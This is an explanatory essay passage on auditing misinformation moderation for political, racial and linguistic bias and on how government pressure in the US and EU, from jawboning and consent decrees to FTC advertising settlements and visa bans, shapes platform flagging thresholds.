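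Researchers could check whether posts making the same false claim are treated differently depending on the politics of the accounts behind them, but they would soon run short of matches. In late 2020, for example, very few Democrats were claiming that Democrats had stolen the election. The test works best for falsehoods that both sides spread, such as fake disaster footage or a wrong polling date. Comparing different claims requires someone to judge whether they are equally false and equally harmful, which reopens the dispute about who should decide.

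Comparing matched cases also cannot reveal bias in the rules. A platform would pass this test if it banned a falsehood popular with one side and enforced the ban on everyone, even if it allowed an equally harmful falsehood popular with the other side. Facebook could have enforced its ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made equally against both parties and still have been wrong to impose it.

Researchers have found political bias in some kinds of moderation. The University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* describes research on more than a hundred Reddit communities, where volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments that went against their own politics. Because these volunteers control their own forums, the result is weak evidence about bias in company staff or software, but it shows that researchers can detect this kind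 of bias when they have the removed comments.

### Dialect, language and minority groups

In *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*, Macpherson (2025) reviewed eight years of research for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group. Macpherson found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives unfairly, but concluded that unfair moderation overwhelmingly affects groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities and women. Most of the evidence for the second conclusion concerns policies on hate speech, nudity and other content, and little of it concerns misinformation.

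*Analyzing COVID-19 disinformation on Twitter using the hashtags #scamdemic and #plandemic* examines people who used these hashtags, which promote conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Twitter suspended 21.6% of them during 2020, and Black users and men were disproportionately likely to be suspended. People who use the same hashtag don't necessarily post the same things, so the study has the same weakness as a raw count of suspended conservatives. *I Won the Election!* (2021) describes a difference in enforcement by language. Two tweets gave the same information in English and French, and Twitter put a warning only on the English one. A single pair can't establish a pattern, but a pattern could easily arise if a company builds its tools for English first.

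The evidence on hate speech is stronger. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English or by a Black user. Some of the bias came from the training labels, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers drew their attention to its dialect. Nobody seems to have measured whether misinformation classifiers have the same bias.

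The consultancy BSR studied Meta's moderation of the May 2021 fighting between Israelis and Palestinians at the company's request. Its 2022 report found that Meta had removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR described the bias as unintentional. The errors mostly involved hate speech and support for violent groups, not false claims, but a platform could make the same mistake with misinformation by building a classifier for only one side's language.

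Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed social media users about content removals of every kind. Conservative, transgender and Black respondents all reported more removals than other respondents. Conservatives' removed posts often involved misinformation, hate speech or other content that broke the rules. Transgender respondents described losing posts about queer issues or having posts wrongly removed as "adult", and Black respondents described losing posts about racism. Many of the posts these two groups lost followed the rules or fell into grey areas.

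A higher removal rate is no more proof of bias against Black or transgender people than it is of bias against conservatives. Haimson and colleagues also asked what the removed posts contained, and the answers support a claim of bias more strongly for transgender and Black respondents than for conservative ones. But those answers came from the people whose posts were removed, so auditors would need to see the posts to confirm them.

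### What an auditor should test

No single test covers every way that enforcement can be unfair, so a full audit would combine several.

| Test | How to run it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Have balanced panels judge a random sample of each group's posts, with the authors' names hidden | All kinds of posts, including removed and unflagged ones, and the authors' group |
| Errors | Use the panels' verdicts to compare recall and false positive rates between groups | The platform's flags and scores for the same posts |
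| Matched cases | Compare decisions on near-identical posts from different groups | Each post's text, date, reach and penalty |
| Rules | List harmful falsehoods that each side spreads, and check which ones the platform acts on | Dated lists of banned claims, and the reasons for adding them |
| Selection | Check whose posts users report, software ranks highly and reviewers skip | Reports, queues and a sample of posts that never entered a queue |
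| Severity | Compare the penalty, delay and appeal result for the same violation | Timestamps, account histories and appeal records |
| Wording | Run the same claim through the classifier in several dialects and languages | Access to the classifier, and fluent speakers to write the versions |

Tests for political bias should look closely at user reports, because accurate reviewing would not correct an imbalance in who gets reported. *Spiral of Silence* (2025), a theoretical study of how platforms moderate toxic posts, warns that people may report opponents to silence them, especially around elections and protests.

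Test accounts could supply some of the missing data. For *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) ran automated Twitter accounts that initially differed only in the news source they followed. They found no strong or consistent political bias in the news feed. Auditors could use similar accounts to post matched claims and see which ones the platform penalises. They would have to avoid spreading falsehoods to real people, perhaps by posting only true claims that look doubtful.

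Auditors depend on the platforms for most of the other tests. Goldstein and colleagues could study removed Facebook posts only because another team had happened to collect them daily before they disappeared. Macpherson notes that Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, the tool that team used, and that X has raised the price of its data. The EU publishes platforms' statements of reasons in a database, which *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) used to audit moderation around an election. The database shows, for example, that LinkedIn acted in September 2024 on content about 45 days old. But it leaves out the posts and the accounts, so auditors cannot use it to tell whether the people affected were on the left or the right.

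Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request more detailed data from large platforms, including data for studying risks to freedom of expression. The United States has no equivalent law. Even with access, auditors would have to infer people's politics or race, which is error-prone and intrusive. The wording test avoids this problem, and a platform could run it before launching a classifier, without showing anyone a false post.

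## Handling pressure from governments

An audit can show that a platform treats two political sides differently, but it usually can't show why. One possible cause is government pressure. If a government punishes a platform for leaving up falsehoods but not for wrongly flagging true posts, the platform has good reason to lower its threshold for flagging posts. Many of the extra flags may then be on posts by people who disagree with that government.

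### How a threat moves the threshold

The earlier classifier ran on a million posts. If the platform considers it equally bad to flag a true post and to miss a false one, it flags only posts scoring above 0.95, which are 4,000 false posts and 990 true ones.

Suppose a government threatens fines that make each missed falsehood cost the company four times as much as a wrong flag. The company should then flag any post with more than a 20% chance of being false. This adds the posts scoring between 0.8 and 0.95, about 25% of which are false. With no change in the software's accuracy, the company catches 3,000 more falsehoods but also flags 9,900 true posts, ten times as many as before.

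Legal scholars use the term "collateral censorship" for cases in which a government threatens an intermediary over other people's speech and the intermediary suppresses lawful speech to protect itself. The intermediary has little reason to hold back because most of the harm falls on others. If a platform wrongly flags a post about lead in a town's water, the woman who wrote it loses her audience and her neighbours miss a warning, but the platform is barely affected. The US Supreme Court recognised the problem in 1959, when it struck down a Los Angeles law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The justices reasoned that booksellers would respond by selling only what they had inspected.

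Threats can also raise the threshold. If a government made each wrong flag cost the company five times as much as a missed falsehood, the threshold would rise to 83%. Even in the highest-scoring group, only about 80% of posts are false, so the company would stop flagging posts altogether.

Officials can have these effects without passing a law by jawboning, which means informally pressuring a private company to restrict or carry speech. Sperry (2026) points out in *Censorship-by-Proxy* that officials can put pressure on advertising agencies instead of platforms. Platforms depend on advertisers, who rely on agencies, so a threat to an agency can change what a platform or news site can profitably publish.

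### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting speech. It does not bind private companies, so Facebook does not violate it by labelling, demoting or removing a post. The amendment also protects many of those decisions. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that deciding the right balance of private expression is "no job for government" (quoted in Sullum, 2026, *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media*).

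In *Moody*, the Supreme Court struck down neither law, but sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. Its reasoning mainly concerned feeds such as Facebook's, where the company applies its own content rules, and it left open whether the same reasoning applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful. A platform that leaves misinformation decisions to a language model could face the same question. A label in the platform's own name would probably be easier to defend, since it is more clearly the company's speech.

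Officials may also speak and try to persuade, as when a health minister calls a post false and asks a platform to review it. The Supreme Court stated the limit in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), writing that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as Sperry quotes. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it and had offered to be lenient about their other violations if they did. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

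Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A state water regulator who emails a platform to say that a woman's post misreads water test results is persuading. If the governor's office sends the same email and mentions a pending bill to tax the platform, it is probably coercing, even if it makes no explicit threat. Many real cases fall between the two, because a request from someone who can regulate a company may feel like a threat even when it is polite.

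### The pandemic lawsuit

In July 2021, the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, called health misinformation an "urgent threat" in an advisory and said that tackling it might take legislation or regulation. A day later, President Joe Biden said that Facebook and similar companies were "killing people". According to Sullum, the White House communications director said platforms "should be held accountable" and raised the possibility of making them more liable for users' posts. The press secretary told reporters that platforms had a responsibility to stop amplifying misinformation, then immediately mentioned the president's support for a strong antitrust programme. In private, officials pressed companies to remove or demote posts and ban the users responsible.

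The officials' defence was that vaccine misinformation was "a life-or-death issue", as the press secretary put it, and governments do have a duty to warn people in an epidemic. But by the tests used in *Vullo*, the references to liability and antitrust look more like threats than warnings. Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that the government pressure had been wrong and he regretted not being more outspoken about it. His statement does not show which rules the pressure changed. In May 2021, Facebook dropped its rule against claims that COVID-19 was man-made, so the public accusations in July cannot have caused that rule, though earlier private contacts may have contributed to it.

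Missouri, Louisiana and several people whose posts had been restricted by platforms sued federal officials in 2022. In July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty ruled that officials had probably violated the First Amendment, and ordered agencies to stop pressuring platforms. An appeals court largely agreed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the order in *Murthy v. Missouri*, by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. To get an order about future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict their posts. The majority noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had tightened some rules before the officials got involved. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called the officials' messages "virtual demands".

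The standing requirement is especially hard to meet when software does the moderating. Suppose an official's emailed threat leads a company to lower its flagging threshold from 0.95 to 0.8. The change affects thousands of users, but none of them can see the old threshold, their own score or the email. Each would struggle to show that the government caused a particular flag, even if people inside the company could clearly see the overall effect.

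### What the consent decree covers

The case went back to Doughty. President Donald Trump then returned to office and, on his first day, signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of censorship. On 23 March 2026, the government and the plaintiffs agreed to settle through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. Doughty signed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree*.

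The decree in *Missouri v. Biden*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, restricts three agencies: the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose work includes election security. They may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them remove or demote protected speech, including by changing their algorithms. They also may not direct or veto moderation decisions. The ban lasts ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. The examples below involve Jill Hines, a plaintiff and health activist.

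| Hypothetical case | Does the decree forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The CDC tells Facebook that a post by Hines about vaccines is wrong | No. Agencies may share information and say that posts are inaccurate |
| The CDC threatens Facebook with a penalty it has no legal authority to impose unless it demotes the post | Yes |
| The CDC makes the same threat about another user's post | No. That user is not a plaintiff |
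| The White House makes the threat about Hines's post | No. The ban binds only the three agencies |
| The CDC makes the threat to TikTok about Hines's post | No. TikTok is not one of the five platforms |

The threats in the last three rows would probably still violate the First Amendment, and the people affected could still sue, but they could not rely on the decree. Missouri's and Louisiana's official accounts count as plaintiffs' accounts, but their residents' accounts do not. An agency that breaks the terms has 15 business days to correct the violation. After that, the court can order it to retract the offending statement and declare the statement void, but the decree does not let the court impose a fine.

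In a statement from the Justice Department (2026), Attorney General Pamela Bondi said the Biden administration had "coerced" companies and called the settlement and another like it a key step in undoing the abuse. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the settlement had powerfully preserved freedom of speech. MTSU cites praise from the Washington Post's editorial board, which expects future litigants to use the decree as an example when officials next bully platforms.

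A more sceptical reading is that the settlement is weak evidence of what happened in 2021, because neither side had much reason to defend the Biden officials. By 2026, the government agreed with the people suing it. Two of the original plaintiffs, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, had withdrawn to take jobs at the National Institutes of Health and its parent department, both on the defendants' side. The decree contains no admission that the Biden officials did anything wrong. Sullum, who thinks the Biden administration's campaign was objectionable, argues that the settlement also does nothing to stop the Trump administration from pressing platforms in the opposite direction.

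One of its general principles does bear directly on labelling. Both sides agreed that calling speech "misinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection, whoever applies the label. That is correct under American law, which treats most false statements as lawful. The principle limits what a government may punish, but it doesn't stop a private company from attaching a label.

### Pressure not to label

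Some government pressure has aimed to stop platforms from labelling. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a visa ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts an early example. In 2020, after a platform attached a fact-check to one of Trump's posts about postal voting, he issued an executive order condemning "selective censorship" and told agencies to review platforms' speech restrictions.

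In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, opened an inquiry into "potentially illegal" moderation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented this as a blow against "the tyranny of Big Tech", according to Sullum. In February 2026 Ferguson wrote to Apple about claims that Apple News left out conservative outlets. He suggested that leaving them out might break consumer law if it conflicted with the service's terms or customers' reasonable expectations. R Street's *The Federal Trade Commission Should Not Be the Ideological Speech Police* notes that Ferguson denied in the letter that he was the speech police, but argues that the letter clearly implied that Apple should change its choices or risk enforcement.

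Lambert and Cooper (2026), in *Fake News*, dispute the inquiry's premises. They cite the research on partisan enforcement and argue that, even if some platforms did suppress particular views, nobody has shown that those ideas became harder to find across the market. They also expect the FTC to lose in court, partly because *Moody* protects platforms' editorial choices. But a legal threat can work even if the case would fail at trial, since a company may change its rules to avoid the cost of litigation.

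### The advertising settlements

The FTC has got further with its competition-law case against advertising agencies, which choose where companies' advertisements appear. According to the complaint quoted in MediaPost's *FTC* (2026), large agencies used their trade associations to agree on a minimum standard for "brand safety", and sites that carried "misinformation" fell below it and risked losing all advertising. The FTC argues that the agencies should have competed over such standards. A website rejected by one agency can seek business from the others, but not if they all apply the same standard.

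Dentsu, Publicis and WPP settled on 15 April 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, UPI reported. Omnicom had accepted similar terms in September 2025 as a condition of merging with Interpublic. The FTC later announced that Havas had also settled, which put all of the "Big Six" agencies under such orders.

The WPP settlement, *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026), addresses the charge of collusion by forbidding agreements with rival agencies to avoid particular publishers' news or political content. It also stops WPP, even when acting alone, from directing clients' advertising with lists based on political viewpoint, on judgements that reporting is "misinformation", or on journalistic standards set by a third party. WPP can still use such a list if a client expressly asks for it, but may not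 offer that client's list to anyone else. The order lasts ten years and requires WPP to report how often publishers appear on clients' lists that are based on political ideology.

The second clause is hard to justify on competition grounds alone, because an agency that decides on its own that a website is unreliable, and advises its clients to avoid it, has not conspired with anybody. The FTC could reply that a ban on agreements would be hard to enforce if all the agencies kept buying the same ratings. That may be true, but the order singles out ratings by subject, including the judgements of reliability that labelling systems depend on.

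### What happened to NewsGuard

NewsGuard sells its ratings of news outlets to advertisers and also supplies them to researchers. In May 2025, the FTC demanded records covering its methods, customers and communications since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued the FTC in February 2026, alleging retaliation for its journalism. Before chairing the FTC, Andrew Ferguson had written that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media.

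In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson rejected NewsGuard's charge of retaliation. He argued that the company was one of many recipients of such demands in a broad investigation, with 17 still outstanding, and that his statements simply announced a priority. He added that NewsGuard had not changed what it published. Its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, but Ferguson considered such costs part of any inquiry.

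The fact that the FTC sent demands to other groups does not rule out retaliation, because the agency could be retaliating against more than one critic. One recipient was Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had also criticised platforms. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked the FTC's investigation of the group, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to Media Matters (2025). An appeals court kept the block in place that October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

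The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard on 16 April 2026, the day after the three agencies settled, saying that the settlements had resolved the issue. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made things worse by stopping agencies from buying its ratings, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. A judge refused to temporarily block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and the appeals court heard the case in October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked about that harm. No ruling seems to have followed by early December.

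The dispute could affect misinformation labels even though it is about advertising. If NewsGuard loses income, it may rate fewer outlets, and developers who train classifiers on its scores would have less data or older data. A rating company might also hesitate to give a low score to an outlet with powerful friends. There is no sign that NewsGuard has done so, but a new company might, having seen what happened to NewsGuard. If NewsGuard's ratings are biased against conservatives, as Ferguson believes, a rival could publish different ones and researchers could compare both sets with the accuracy of each outlet's articles, neither of which requires a government order.

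### Visas for people who check facts

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. The policy soon affected non-officials too. In December, according to press reports that the government acknowledged, the State Department told consular staff to search the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. If staff found that an applicant had been involved in fact-checking, content moderation or "trust and safety", they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible.

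Later that month, Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk that X would face penalties if it did not curb illegal content. The others worked for private groups: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites, and two leaders of HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse. Rubio also determined that Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident, could be deported. Rubio said the five had led efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints.

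The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued. The government defended a narrower policy than the one it had applied. Its lawyer said the policy targeted people who help foreign governments censor, and that someone who merely advocates moderation "has nothing to fear". On 14 July 2026, Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power against their speech, and he found Breton's case harder to decide than the others. But the government had not connected any of the private researchers to such power. Boasberg found that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because a foreigner who campaigned for less moderation had no comparable reason to worry.

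The ruling is preliminary and does not decide whether any individual visa refusal was lawful, but it records clear effects on people who study platforms. The coalition had stopped holding in-person events in the United States, and members had narrowed their research or avoided speaking. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) quotes the court's account of Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, who said she had censored herself in her writing and public speaking. Researchers gave sworn accounts of a chilling effect among themselves, though direct evidence of a similar effect on users whose posts are labelled is scarce.

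Techdirt makes the familiar argument that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor. This would not persuade someone who believes foreign campaigners and regulators work together to pressure American companies. The stronger objection to the visa policy is that it punished people for what they published and advocated, without proof that any government had acted through them.

### What European law asks of platforms

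The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but other EU and national laws define what is illegal, and they don't prohibit most false claims. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections, public debate, public health and fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

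A hoax about a polling date could be part of such a risk. A platform might respond by linking to the electoral authority, changing what its feed recommends, paying fact-checkers or attaching labels. The law does not require it to remove every lawful falsehood. A platform can also show that it takes the risk seriously by joining the EU's code of conduct on disinformation.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee say this amounts to censorship that also harms Americans. The subtitle of the committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) says the Act "compels global censorship". The committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) says that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has used more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 to press platforms into changing their worldwide rules. The proposed mechanism is plausible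 because a company may find it cheaper to keep one rulebook than several, so a change made for the EU can also apply in the US. R Street reports that the committee produced internal documents showing that TikTok had updated its global guidelines mainly to comply with the Act.

In *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee replied that the Act requires companies to remove illegal content, much as American laws do for child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement. The European Commission denied interfering in national elections, according to Particle.news' *House Judiciary Report Says EU’s DSA Reaches Beyond Europe*. The same article cites a review by the French broadcaster TF1, which found that the Republicans had confused the Commission's non-binding guidelines with legal obligations.

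The distinction matters legally, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. A suggestion carries more pressure when it comes from a regulator that can fine a company 6% of its turnover, and American courts recognise this when they ask whether an official has power over the company. A duty to reduce a vaguely defined risk also encourages collateral censorship, because a company can't be sure how much reduction will be enough. The State Department itself reportedly found "no evidence" that EU member states were overreaching under the Act, which gives the critics little support, but the committee mainly accuses the Commission.

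The Commission's enforcement record supports its side better than its denials do. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving up false posts. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, and the United States later said it would join X's legal challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. X proposed changes to fix the breaches. The EU accepted them in July 2026 and called them an important step in the right direction, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). CCDH's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) describes a year focused on children's safety and addictive design. CCDH, Ahmed's organisation, wants strict enforcement, so it would have had good reason to publicise any crackdown on misinformation.

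European law also gives platforms some reason to avoid wrong flags. They must assess risks to free expression, and users have a right to an explanation and an appeal. The European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta had promised to make its moderation decisions easier to challenge. These duties will restrain a cautious company only if it believes the Commission would also fine it for suppressing too much. A large fine for wrongly demoting true posts would be the most convincing answer to the House committee.

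### Making pressure visible

A platform can't stop officials from contacting it, and should not want to, because a health agency may be the first to know that a rumour about a poisoned medicine is false. It can pass officials' messages to reviewers as information and have them apply existing rules, without treating the sender's rank as evidence.

A platform can also publish dated records of government requests and of changes to its own rules and thresholds. If it lowered its threshold for vaccine posts a week after a minister threatened it with a fine, outsiders could at least ask why. Such records would have made the pandemic lawsuit easier to decide, whichever way the evidence pointed. Some requests would have to stay confidential for a time, for example during a criminal investigation, and officials could still avoid the record by telephoning. Companies may also fear that publishing a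 threat will provoke another, so the records would work best if every large platform kept them and officials also had to disclose their contacts with platforms.
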